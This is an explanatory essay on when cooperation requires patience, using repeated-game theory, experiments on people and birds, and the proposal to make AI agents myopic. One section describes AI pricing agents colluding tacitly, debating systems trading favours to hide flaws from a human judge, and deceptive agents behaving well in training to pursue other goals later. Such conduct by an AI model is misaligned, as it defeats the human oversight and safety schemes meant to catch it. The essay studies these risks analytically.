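# Which kinds of beneficial cooperation need patience and which do not

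## Patience, repeated games and the proposal to make AI agents short-sighted

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each party gets depends on the others' choices as well as its own. One of its main subjects is cooperation between parties who could each do better, at least for the moment, by cheating. Much of this cooperation survives only because the parties expect to deal with each other again and care how those later dealings go. Other cooperation doesn't depend on future dealings. For example, drivers who keep to the same side of the road gain nothing by crossing over, even if they never meet again.

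Whether cooperation needs patience now matters for the design of AI agents. Some researchers worry that AI agents will collude with one another or pursue long plans that nobody asked for. One proposed safeguard is to build "myopic" agents, which give no weight to anything beyond a short horizon. How much harm this safeguard would do depends on how much useful cooperation requires agents to care about the future, and working that out takes a few ideas from game theory.

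### Two flatmates and a kitchen

Ana and Ben share a flat. Every Sunday, each decides whether to clean the kitchen or skip it, without knowing what the other will do. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one party, counting everything that party cares about. The table gives Ana's payoff first and Ben's second.

| | Ben cleans | Ben skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cleans** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
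| **Ana skips** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both clean, the work is light and the kitchen is fine. If only Ben cleans, Ana has a clean kitchen and a free afternoon, while Ben has done all the work and resents it. If both skip, they live with the mess. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, with cleaning as "cooperating" and skipping as "defecting". *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of laboratory experiments, uses the standard letters for the four payoffs: T for defecting on a cooperator (5 in the kitchen example), R for joint cooperation (3), P for joint defection (1) and S for cooperating with a defector (0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Theorists often add that 2R must exceed T + S, as it does here (6 against 5), so that taking turns at exploiting each other does not beat steady cooperation.

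A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. "Both clean" is not an equilibrium, because Ana could skip and move from 3 to 5. That gain of 2 is the temptation. "Only Ben cleans" is not an equilibrium either, since Ben could stop and move from 0 to 1. "Both skip" is an equilibrium, because whoever started cleaning alone would drop from 1 to 0. It is the only equilibrium of a single Sunday, and it leaves each flatmate with 1, although each would get 3 if both cleaned.

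This follows only if the payoffs reflect everything the parties care about. If Ana were fond enough of Ben, her payoffs would change and the game would be a different one. *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Nobel Prize's background paper on that year's economics award, notes in a footnote that if the payoffs are only money, a perfectly rational player may cooperate out of concern for the other's income.

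A single Sunday is the stage game. Playing it every Sunday makes it a repeated game, in which each party can base today's choice on what happened before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a move can then reward or punish what the other side did earlier, and so encourage it to cooperate later. The bluntest strategy of this kind is grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other side defects once, then defects forever.

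Suppose Ben plays grim trigger. The stage game is unchanged, so Ana still gains 2 if she skips this Sunday. But on every later Sunday she gets at most 1 instead of 3, so she loses at least 2 a week for as long as they share the flat. Whether she is better off overall depends on how much the later Sundays count.

### What a later payoff is worth now

Game theorists measure patience with a discount factor δ, a number from 0 to 1. Each round of delay multiplies a payoff's present value by δ, so a payoff of x that arrives t rounds from now is worth δᵗ × x today. For example, 10 units three rounds away are worth δ × δ × δ × 10 today.

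| δ | 10 units, three rounds away, are worth now | Average number of rounds, if δ is the chance of another |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.29 | 10 |

*Infinitely Repeated Games*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives two readings of δ. In the first, the agent cares more about the near term than the long term. In the second, the agent cares about the future as much as the present, but the game has a 1 − δ chance of ending after each round. The last column uses the second reading. If Ben may move out in any week with probability 0.1, a payoff of 10 units three weeks away has a 72.9% chance of arriving, so it is worth 7.29 units today to Ana even if she is not at all impatient.

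Experimenters rely on the second reading because they can't make volunteers more patient, but they can control how long a game is likely to last. After each round, a random draw decides whether another follows, a method that Dal Bó and Fréchette trace to work by Roth and Murnighan in 1978. In one experiment in their survey, cooperation was four times as high in prisoner's dilemmas with a 0.75 chance of continuing as in one-off games.

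The arithmetic is the same whether δ stands for patience or for the chance of another round, but different interventions change each one. A landlord who offers a longer lease raises the chance of another round without making the tenant more patient. A rule about how an AI agent weighs later payoffs changes the agent's patience but not the chance of another round. When both factors matter, δ is their product, so an agent that gives the next round a weight of 0.9 and has an even chance of reaching it acts on a δ of 0.45. If the weight is zero, δ is zero, however long the relationship would have lasted. A strict rule against looking ahead would therefore affect all of an agent's dealings, including those with partners it is certain to meet again.

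### The folk theorem

If the players in an endlessly repeated game are patient enough, they can sustain many cooperative outcomes that would be unstable if they met only once. Some of these outcomes benefit everyone, but others, such as price-fixing, benefit the players but harm other people.

This result is called the folk theorem because several game theorists believed something like it in the 1950s, before anyone had proved it. Robert Aumann gave a precise and general proof in 1959 for players who care about their average payoff over an infinite future. In 1971, James Friedman extended part of the result to players who discount later payoffs, as long as they don't discount them too heavily.

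*A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives a simple version. Suppose the stage game has a Nash equilibrium, and some other combination of choices gives every party strictly more. Then there is some discount factor below 1 such that, if every party is at least that patient, they can play the better combination in every round as a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which nobody makes a threat that they would not want to carry out when the time came. In the kitchen, the Nash equilibrium is for both flatmates to skip cleaning, but each is better off if both clean. Each threatens to go back to skipping if the other skips, and the threat is believable because skipping is the best reply to a partner who skips.

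Fuller versions of the theorem show that, with enough patience, almost any pattern that gives both Ana and Ben more than 1 a week on average can be stable. The threshold is 1 because each can secure that much by skipping, whatever the other does. Suppose Ana cleans every week and Ben cleans two weeks in three. Ana averages 2 and Ben about 3.7. This is unfair to Ana, but she still does better than if neither ever cleaned, so the threat that Ben will stop cleaning for good can hold her to it. Neither of them ever cleaning is also an equilibrium, at any level of patience. Dal Bó and Fréchette note a long-standing complaint that the theory is too loose, because both cooperation and defection are possible among sufficiently patient players, so patience alone doesn't explain why they cooperate.

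The mechanism can also sustain bargains that outsiders would not welcome. The Nobel Prize paper analyses a market in which several firms sell the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. If the firms met in the market only once, competition would push the price down to cost. If they keep meeting there indefinitely and do not discount future profits too heavily, they can all charge the monopoly price without talking to each other or signing a contract, because each expects that undercutting the others would bring on competitive prices for good. The same logic applies to farmers who share pastures or irrigation systems, whom the award's popular summary, the Nobel Prize's *Conflict and cooperation through the lens of game theory* (2005), lists in the same sentence as such firms.

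### Why anyone would want short-sighted agents

A myopia requirement is a rule that obliges developers to train or build AI agents that optimise only up to a stated horizon, such as a single action, a task or a day. In the strictest case, the discount factor δ is 0 and only the present round counts. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on whether such agents could be safe, uses the term "time-limited myopic" for "agents with a time discount rate of zero", meaning agents that give the future no weight. In economics, a discount *rate* of zero means the opposite, that the future counts in full. The idea has moved some way from essays towards engineering, and the best-known attempt is a training method called MONA.

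One reason for the proposal is to prevent collusion, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. A tacit bargain between sellers is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the public wants the players to defect. The paper cites German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed. The case shows that the harm is real, but not that a short horizon would prevent it, because nobody measured the software's patience.

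Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested the link more directly. They had pairs of competing language-model agents set prices for up to 1,000 rounds, with ten runs for each pairing. Each agent's prompt included a discount factor (δ). The competitive price in the simulated market was $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.92. Two agents with δ = 0.95 settled at $1.80, 22% above the competitive price, and they often cited avoiding a price war in their written reasoning. Two agents with δ = 0 settled at $1.47. A patient agent paired with a myopic one ended at an average of $1.62, 10% above the competitive price.

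The two matched pairs behaved as the theory predicts. The mixed pair is harder to explain, since in theory a bargain needs patience on both sides, yet the price stayed high. This may have happened partly without a bargain, because in markets of this type a seller's best price rises when its rival charges more, even if the seller considers only its current profit. Patience also did not guarantee collusion, as five patient agents never reached stable collusion and ended only 3% above the competitive price.

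The experiment may also help explain why the proposal is for a *requirement*. Keppo and colleagues treat an agent's horizon as a choice made by the firm that deploys it, and a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to set it to zero in the prompt. The effect of a sentence in a prompt is limited evidence about agents whose training made them patient.

Collusion could also undermine AI safety work. Hammond and colleagues observe that many promising ways of keeping advanced AI safe depend on AI systems *not* cooperating. In a scheme called debate, for instance, two systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and each is supposed to expose the other's errors. If the same two systems debate repeatedly, their position starts to resemble a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each might let the other's errors pass in return for the same favour next time. They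 gain nothing from this trade if one debater's win is exactly the other's loss, so the worry applies where both have a goal besides winning, such as hiding a shared flaw from the judge. A debater that gives no weight to the next debate has no reason to make such a trade.

The other main reason concerns a single agent with a long plan. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes deception as "sacrificing reward now for reward later": an AI system with the wrong goals gives up some progress towards them by behaving well during training, so that it is free to pursue them afterwards. The essay illustrates this with a button that gives the agent 1 unit of reward in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. The designers want an agent that reliably presses the button, because holding back means giving up reward now for the sake of later, as deception does. With a discount factor of δ, pressing is worth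 1 − 10δ, so an agent holds back once δ exceeds 0.1. Mild impatience is therefore not enough to make the agent press, and the larger the later reward, the closer to zero δ has to be.

Even zero patience may not be enough, as the essay's title suggests. Training that rewards only short-term results does not guarantee that the agent will care only about them. And an agent that does care only about the present episode might still refrain from pressing, by an argument known as superrationality. It reasons that its predecessor thought just as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so it gains 1 unit and loses 10. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, and it loses nothing. So requiring myopia removes the ordinary reason for long schemes and tacit bargains, but some unusual reasons remain.

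Requiring AI agents to be myopic would remove concern for future rewards as a reason to cooperate, and much of the cooperation that depends on it is worth having. Hammond and colleagues list "simply caring more for future rewards" among the ways to make AI agents more cooperative. Two agents that give future rewards no weight (δ = 0) would not fix prices, but they also would not keep a shared kitchen clean or share an irrigation channel if future rewards were their only reason to do so. This raises the question of which beneficial arrangements would be lost along with the harmful ones, and how many.

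## How to tell whether an act of cooperation needs a future

Some cooperative arrangements would survive among agents that give the future no weight. A short calculation using only the payoffs of a single round can usually identify them, because cooperation without a future has to be worthwhile for each party in that round.

### The temptation test

The test has four steps.

1. Write down the payoffs that the agents act on, which may not be the money that their owners earn.
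2. Name the cooperative plan, meaning what each party should do in the present round.
3. Work out each party's temptation. Assume that everyone else keeps to the plan, find the most that the party could get this round by doing something else, and subtract what it gets from the plan.
4. If nobody's temptation is above zero, the plan holds even at δ = 0. A party whose temptation is above zero needs a future, or a substitute for one, to keep it to the plan.

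In the kitchen example, the plan is for both flatmates to clean. Each has a temptation of 2 to skip it, so both need a reason to clean beyond the payoffs from a single Sunday.

Step 4 works because a plan that tempts nobody is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. An agent with δ = 0 compares only the payoffs of the present round, so it has no reason to break such a plan. If its temptation is positive, it breaks the plan at once.

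Anything that changes the payoffs of the current round can substitute for a future, such as an immediate fine or a contract under which neither side receives anything until both deliver. It has to take effect before the agent's horizon ends. A possible lawsuit next year may deter an agent that cares about next year, but not one that cares only about today.

The table applies the test to seven standard situations. The battle-of-the-sexes payoffs and the rule for the public-goods game come from *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011). A negative temptation is the amount a party would lose by leaving the plan.

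| Situation | Cooperative plan | Each party's payoff from the plan | Best alternative this round | Temptation | Who needs a future? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma**: the kitchen | Both clean | 3 | Skip: 5 | 2 | Both |
| **Public-goods game**: four people have 10 each; a pot doubles whatever they put in and splits it equally | All put in 10 | 20 | Put in nothing: 25 | 5 | All four |
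| **Trust game**: Ana can send Ben 10, which triples on the way; Ben chooses how much to send back | Ana sends 10, Ben returns 15 | 15 | Ana keeps her 10; Ben keeps all 30 | Ana −5, Ben 15 | Ben only |
| **Stag hunt**: two hunters can catch a stag only together; either can catch a hare alone | Both hunt the stag | 48 | Hunt a hare: 25 | −23 | Nobody |
| **Battle of the sexes**: a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different events | Both go to the event that one of them prefers | 2 and 1 | Go to the other event alone: 0 | −2 and −1 | Nobody |
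| **Common-payoff team**: two agents score 10 each if both lift a crate, and 0 otherwise | Both lift | 10 | Don't lift: 0 | −10 | Nobody |
| **Simultaneous trade**: each side values what it gets at 5 and what it gives up at 3; the swap happens only if both hand over | Both hand over | 2 | Refuse: 0 | −2 | Nobody |

In the public-goods game, the temptation to keep one's money grows with the size of the group. If the pot multiplies contributions by c and n people share it equally, someone who puts in one unit gets back c/n, so keeping the unit gains 1 − c/n. When c is 2, the gain is 0.5 per unit in a group of four and 0.9 in a group of twenty.

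The trust game shows why the test has to be applied to each party separately, since one tempted party is enough to prevent cooperation. Ana would rather send the money and get 15 back than keep her 10, but she won't send it if she expects Ben to keep everything. Only Ben has to care about the future. If the two deal with each other repeatedly, a patient Ben returns the 15 so that Ana will send again. Ana can be completely short-sighted, as long as she sends money only when she expects Ben to return enough of it this time. A rule that made people short-sighted would therefore end the arrangement only if it applied to Ben.

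Whether the trade needs a future depends on how the parties carry it out. If they mail their goods to each other instead of swapping them on the spot, each can keep its own item and still receive the other's. Doing so is worth 5 instead of 2, so the temptation to cheat is 3, and the trade becomes a prisoner's dilemma even though the goods and their values are the same.

A plan that passes the test is stable once the parties expect each other to follow it, but they may never come to expect that. Two hunters who each expect the other to chase hares will both chase hares, and that outcome is also stable. Patience may or may not help them escape it, but they are stuck because of their expectations, not because of cheating.

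### What the agents care about

The first step can change the answer, because payoffs include everything a party cares about. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* explains that this can include how others fare, since people may be altruistic, dislike inequality, or feel spite or envy. An AI agent likewise acts on the goals its training and instructions have given it, which may include the interests of the person it is dealing with.

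Suppose that each flatmate adds α times the other's payoff to their own. If both clean, Ana now gets R + αR. If she skips while Ben cleans, she gets T + αS. Cleaning is at least as good for her when

R + αR ≥ T + αS, which means α ≥ (T − R) / (R − S).

The top of the fraction is what Ana gains by skipping, and the bottom is what Ben loses when she does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, she gains 2 and he loses 3, so the threshold is 2/3. The next table shows what each outcome is worth to a flatmate at different values of α.

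| α | Both clean | Skip while the other cleans | Clean alone | Both skip | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 5 | 5 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | −1 |

At α = 2/3 or more, the flatmates can keep the kitchen clean without any patience, so they would lose nothing under a rule that set δ to 0. Two AI agents that cared this much about both of their owners would be in the same position, even though the owners' payoffs still form a prisoner's dilemma.

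If the flatmates care a little about each other (α = 0.5), each still prefers to skip if the other cleans (5 against 4.5), but would now rather clean alone than live in a mess (2.5 against 1.5). In a single round, the stable outcomes are therefore the two in which one flatmate does all the work. These outcomes are stable for any α between 1/4 and 2/3.

A little altruism can also undermine cooperation that rests on threats. Povey (2011), in *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism*, argues that altruism makes punishment less effective and so weakens the incentive to cooperate. In the kitchen example, Ana's grim-trigger threat is empty at α = 0.5, because once Ben has stopped cleaning she would rather clean the kitchen herself. The flatmates would need a different threat, for instance that whoever skips first does all the cleaning from then on. So a bit of altruism plus a bit of patience may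 not always give more cooperation than patience alone.

Conversely, enough spite creates a temptation in a game that had none. If two stag hunters resent each other's success, α is negative. At α = −0.5, hunting the stag together is worth 48 − 24 = 24 to each, less than the 25 a hunter gets from catching a hare while the other comes home with nothing.

Apt and Schäfer turn this idea into a general measure. They add x times the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff, and define a game's selfishness level as the smallest x at which an outcome that is best for the group becomes an equilibrium. Since the total includes the player's own payoff, a level of x corresponds to α = x / (1 + x). The kitchen has a level of 2, which gives the same α of 2/3. The battle of the sexes has a level of 0. The four-person public-goods game has a level of 0.5, so α = 1/3 is enough, because each contribution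 helps three other people.

For some games the level is infinite, including the tragedy of the commons, in which users of a shared resource take too much of it, and two standard models of competing firms. In all of them, a party can make a real gain by moving very slightly away from the best joint outcome, while the group loses almost nothing. For example, a seller that undercuts its rival by a cent takes all the customers, but the two sellers' combined profit hardly changes. A party that gives others' payoffs any less weight than its own therefore still has some temptation to deviate.

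Weighing both parties' payoffs equally removes the temptation to defect. For example, two pricing agents that counted both sellers' profits equally would have no reason to leave the monopoly price, even if they ignored the future entirely (δ = 0). Making agents short-sighted therefore prevents collusion that depends on threats of a price war, but not collusion that depends on shared interests.

### Agents that own a share of each other's rewards

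An agent need not care about its partner to cooperate if it receives part of the partner's payoff. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) studies contracts in which each party keeps a fraction s of its rewards and gives the rest to the others. In the kitchen example, flatmates who both clean get 3 each, whatever s is. A flatmate who skips while the other cleans keeps only 5 × s, so cleaning is at least as good once s falls to 3/5. Giving away 40% of one's rewards then has the same effect as caring about the partner with weight α = 2/3, since 0.4 divided by 0.6 is 2/3.

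Such a contract works in a single round without punishment, but it requires a binding agreement and a currency that all sides value equally. The parties don't always have to share with everyone. In one three-player dilemma in the paper, each player's cooperation helps only one of the other two. The players can keep 75% of their rewards if each gives only to the player whose help it depends on, but only 60% if each splits what it gives away equally between the other two.

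Willis and colleagues use a stricter test than the temptation test, requiring cooperation to be the best choice *whatever* the other side does. Even the stag hunt needs some sharing to pass, and in their version players can keep at most two thirds of their rewards. Nobody gains from cheating in the stag hunt anyway, so the sharing is needed only to remove the risk of hunting the stag alone.

The same group later tested reward sharing on software agents that learn by trial and error. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) placed up to seven agents in a simulated orchard, where apples grow back faster when more of them remain and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Groups of two to four selfish agents managed the orchard fairly well, but groups of five to seven ate everything. The researchers then made seven agents share increasing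 portions of their rewards with one another. When each agent kept 33% of its rewards, the group collected 295 apples on average, and when each kept 29%, it collected 540. At 29%, each agent valued another agent's apple at about 40% of one of its own.

In a second simulation, apples grew only if an agent cleaned a river. The agents' total was highest when each kept 25% of the apples it picked and shared the rest. One agent cleaned full time and picked no apples, but received a share of everyone else's.

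However, each of these agents learned to maximise its rewards over an episode of 2,000 time steps, so none was myopic. Sharing weakened the incentive to grab the last apple before someone else did, but an agent still had to look ahead to see any benefit in leaving an apple on the tree. The experiment shows that shared rewards can replace threats, but not that they can replace foresight.

In a third simulation, even a purely selfish agent did better over a whole episode by cooperating, so it was not a social dilemma, although the immediate rewards made it look like one. Five agents could eat red mushrooms, worth 1 to the eater, or green ones, worth 2 split among all five, so 0.4 to the eater. Eating a red mushroom therefore gave an agent 0.6 more immediately. But each mushroom eaten caused more of the same colour to grow, so an agent that ate green ones led the others to eat more green ones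 later, and it shared in those rewards. Agents that trained in the full group from the start never discovered that eating green mushrooms was better for them, because the benefits arrived many steps after the choice.

Step 3 is ambiguous in the mushroom case because it doesn't specify how long a "round" is. The agents are tempted if a round is one bite, but not if it is an episode. Judging the effect of a myopia requirement requires making the round as long as the horizon the rule allows.

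### People with and without a temptation

Experimenters can check this test. If it is right, how well people keep later consequences in mind should affect cooperation much more when they could gain by cheating on the cooperative plan than when they could not.

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. They recruited 792 people in all, mostly students. In the main sessions, they first gave everyone a reasoning test, then placed higher and lower scorers in separate sessions without telling them why. The participants played one of four games in pairs. After each round there was a 0.75 chance of another round with the same partner (δ = 0.75), so a match lasted four rounds on average. Then everybody moved on to a new partner. The payoffs, in experimental units, were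 these:

| Game | Payoffs | Cooperative plan | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate: 48 each. One defects: 50 for the defector, 12 for the other. Both defect: 25 each | Both cooperate | 2 |
| Battle of the sexes with compromise | Both compromise: 48 each. One insists: 52 for the one who insists, 12 for the other. Both insist: 10 each | Both compromise | 4 |
| Stag hunt | Both hunt the stag: 48 each. Hare: 25, whatever the other does. Stag alone: 0 | Both hunt the stag | −23 |
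| Battle of the sexes | They match: 48 for one, 25 for the other. They fail to match: 0 each | Match, taking turns at the better payoff | −48 and −25 |

The researchers predicted that the two groups would differ only in the prisoner's dilemma and the compromise game, where a player can gain now but lose more later. They based this on "goal neglect", in which people can repeat a rule but fail to apply it. Psychologists have found it more often in people with lower scores on intelligence tests. A player who has decided to cooperate might likewise neglect that plan and take the 50. The other two games offer no immediate gain from doing so.

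The results largely matched the prediction. In the prisoner's dilemma, the groups cooperated at similar rates in their first few matches, but cooperation later rose to 80 to 90% in the high-IQ groups and stayed at about 40% in the low-IQ groups. Much of the gap came from low-IQ players who defected right after a round of mutual cooperation. A similar gap appeared in the compromise game. In the stag hunt, both groups soon learned to hunt the stag and kept doing so. In the battle of the sexes, they coordinated about equally often, with no significant difference, although high-IQ pairs were more likely to take turns.

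High-IQ players cooperated when the game was likely to last long enough for cooperation to benefit them, not simply because they were nicer. When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was low in both IQ groups, apart from one unusual session.

In a separate set of sessions, the researchers grouped people by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust. The more agreeable groups cooperated more in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, with a gap of roughly 10%, but the gap became small as play went on. Any concern these people had for their partners was therefore not what kept cooperation going in the long run.

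The study supports the distinction between games with and without a temptation, but it provides little evidence about patience, because it measured participants' IQ but not how much they valued later payoffs. The researchers' explanation is that low scorers made more mistakes in carrying out a plan, not that they cared less about the future. All four games were also repeated, so the experiment doesn't show directly that people would hunt the stag together in a single meeting. The temptation in the prisoner's dilemma was tiny, 2 units on top of 48, so the groups might have behaved differently with more at stake.

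### Blue jays

Animals provide a more direct test of patience, because many of them discount the future far more steeply than people do. In *Why be nice?*, Stevens and Hauser report an estimate that, to a pigeon, a food reward 45 seconds away is worth only about 3% as much as the same reward now. For humans, money takes years of delay to lose a comparable share of its value. Stevens and Hauser argue that steep discounting is one reason animals often cooperate when the benefit is immediate, as in group hunting, but seldom trade favours over time.

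Nobody had estimated a discount rate for blue jays, but they strongly prefer immediate food, and researchers have tested them in several versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In a 1995 experiment by Clements and Stephens, captive jays did not cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but readily cooperated in a mutualistic game, where they had nothing to gain by cheating.

Stevens and Stephens (2004) varied the payoffs more finely in *The economic basis of cooperation*, using four pairs of jays. Each bird chose between two perches, and the two choices together determined how many food pellets each bird got. Before every test, the birds played a game in which cooperating gave them 3 pellets and defecting gave none, until both cooperated in at least 75% of trials for three days in a row. Then the researchers changed the payoffs and watched for 1,700 trials, about 11 days, to see whether cooperation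 lasted.

| Payoffs in pellets (T, R, P, S) | Temptation | Gain from joint cooperation over joint defection | Both birds cooperated, all trials | Both birds cooperated, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defection pays: 4, 2, 2, 0 | 2 | 0 | 16% | 6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: 5, 3, 2, 0 | 2 | 1 | 23% | 5% |
| Each bird feeds only its partner: 3, 3, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 | 57% | 54% |

Two birds picking perches at random would both cooperate 25% of the time. The top two rows make the most telling comparison because the temptation is the same in both games, but lasting cooperation leaves the birds better off only in the prisoner's dilemma. A patient player would treat the two games differently, but the jays didn't, as we would expect of agents with δ close to zero.

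When each bird could feed only its partner, the temptation was exactly zero, because a bird neither gained nor lost anything in the current trial by cooperating. The plan is therefore stable under the test, but only barely. Both jays cooperated in about half the trials, well above chance. Stevens and Stephens suggest several possible reasons, including a dislike of outcomes with no food and a tendency to cooperate after the partner had done so. An agent that would neither gain nor lose by cheating is a less reliable partner than one that would lose by it.

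Jays can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma under some conditions. *Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stephens, McLinn and Stevens, 2002) reports an experiment with 16 jays in eight pairs. In each pair, one bird chose freely and the apparatus steered the other, called the "stooge". The free bird got 6 pellets for defecting on a cooperator, 4 if both cooperated, 2 if both defected and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The stooge either always defected or played tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the free bird's previous move. In half of the treatments, the birds ate after every play. In the other half, the food collected in a transparent box, where the bird could see it but not reach it until the box opened after every fourth play.

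Cooperation stayed high over 1,000 trials only when the stooge played tit for tat and the food accumulated. When the stooge always defected, cooperation fell towards zero. When the stooge reciprocated but food came after every play, three of the eight birds kept cooperating and the other five gradually stopped.

The box probably mattered because it brought most of the punishment for defecting forward into the same meal as the gain. If each play is a separate meal, a bird that thinks only of its next meal compares 6 pellets for defecting with 4 for cooperating. If four plays make up one meal and the stooge starts by cooperating, constant cooperation earns 4 × 4 = 16 pellets, while constant defection earns 6 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12. Some temptation remained, because a bird that defected only on the fourth play would collect 18. Still, the birds didn't have to become more patient, because the experimenters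 had changed when the consequences arrived, much as a longer round changed the mushroom game.

Stevens and Hauser point out that trading favours takes memory and some ability to count, so impatience may not be the only obstacle for animals. Chia and Dubois (2017), in *Impulsiveness does not prevent cooperation from emerging but reduces its occurrence*, tested zebra finches that took turns to choose in a prisoner's dilemma. They classed the birds as self-controlled or impulsive by whether the birds could hold back from bumping into a transparent tube with seeds inside. Self-controlled pairs cooperated in 41% of choices and impulsive pairs in 27%. Self-controlled birds usually returned a partner's cooperation, while impulsive ones cooperated at about the same rate whatever the partner had done. The experiment involved only four pairs, and it measured control over actions, not the value that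 the birds placed on later food. Carter (2014), in *The reciprocity controversy*, disputes that reciprocity is rare among animals. He argues that it seems rare mainly because researchers came to equate it with tit for tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

A jay that fails to cooperate may be impatient, forgetful or unable to keep track of the game, and the experiments can't fully separate these causes. An AI agent, by contrast, could have a perfect record of every past round and still give the next one no weight. It could identify exactly which partners had cheated, but if its temptation were positive, it would have no reason of its own to treat the honest ones any better.

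## Prisoner's-dilemma cooperation: how much patience it takes

Two parties who are both tempted to cheat can still cooperate if later rounds count for enough. Ana and Ben wouldn't need patience if a contract fined whoever skipped the cleaning, but without one, they have only each other's future behaviour to rely on. How much the future has to count depends on the payoffs in each round. In the kitchen example, next Sunday has to count at least half as much as this one, which is not very demanding. Yet people in experiments often fail to cooperate even when the future counts for much more than the minimum, because each also has to trust the other to cooperate.

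### The grim-trigger threshold

Suppose both flatmates play grim trigger and Ana is wondering whether to skip this Sunday. If she keeps cleaning, she gets R every week, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

If she skips, she gets T this week. Ben then stops cleaning for good, so she skips too and gets P from next week on:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cleaning is at least as good if R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

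δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4 = 0.5. At that level, cleaning and skipping are both worth 6. Cleaning is worth more at δ = 0.6 (7.5 versus 6.5), and skipping is worth more at δ = 0.4 (about 5.7 versus 5).

The numerator is the temptation, and the denominator is the temptation plus R − P, the amount Ana loses in every later week if cooperation breaks down. The threshold is therefore lower when cheating gains her less or when that weekly loss is larger. If skipping while Ben cleans were worth only 3.5 to Ana, she would keep cleaning at any δ of 0.2 or more.

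No other threat works better than grim trigger here. Ana can always secure 1 a week by skipping, so Ben cannot punish her more harshly. If δ is below 0.5, no threat about what they will do in the kitchen can keep both flatmates cleaning every week.

They could still take turns. Suppose Ana cleans alone one week and Ben the next, and each stops for good if the other misses a turn. Whoever has to clean this week gets 0 now and 5 next week, alternating from then on. Refusing gives 1 every week. Taking the turn is at least as good if 5δ / (1 − δ²) ≥ 1 / (1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.25. Taking turns gives each flatmate an average of 2.5 a week instead of 3, but it needs only half as much patience. People don't seem to find this arrangement easily. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey describes an experiment in which the payoffs changed partway through, so that turn-taking could still be stable but steady cooperation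 could not. Cooperation fell quickly, with only some signs of alternation.

Someone with a δ of 0.5 is very impatient by everyday standards. If they discounted each week that heavily, they would value a payoff ten weeks away at about a thousandth of its size. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) make the same point about two firms that sell an identical product at the same cost. Each firm can earn half of the collusive profit in every period, or undercut its rival, take the whole profit once and earn nothing afterwards, so the threshold is again 0.5. If the firms discount the future only because money earns interest, they can sustain the high price at any interest rate up to 100% per period. Most firms can change their prices far more often than once a year, so ordinary impatience rarely stops them from colluding.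 The future is more likely to count for too little because the relationship may end soon, cheating takes a long time to notice, or a rule requires the parties to ignore what comes later.

### When cheating takes time to notice

The basic threshold assumes that Ben reacts the week after Ana skips. Suppose instead that he notices only after k weeks, and that Ana can collect 5 in each of them. Skipping is then worth

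T(1 − δᵏ) / (1 − δ) + δᵏP / (1 − δ).

Comparing this with R / (1 − δ) gives the condition

δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The right-hand side is the same as before, but it now applies to the weight of a payoff k weeks away instead of one week away. The table shows the result for the kitchen. The last column gives the expected length of a relationship if δ is only the chance that it lasts another week.

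| Weeks before Ben reacts (k) | Lowest δ that keeps Ana cleaning | Expected length in weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 15 |

Better monitoring can therefore replace some patience. If Ben checks the kitchen every week instead of every third week, the flatmates can cooperate at a δ of 0.5 instead of 0.79.

Meeting more often helps for a similar reason. A person who gives next week half the weight of this week gives tomorrow a weight of about 0.91, because 0.91 to the seventh power is about 0.5. Two such people could only just sustain cooperation if they met weekly, but could do so easily if they met daily and the payoffs of each round stayed the same. Ivaldi and colleagues list frequent interaction and market transparency among the conditions that make collusion easier. Neither helps an agent with δ = 0, since zero multiplied by itself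 is still zero.

### Larger groups

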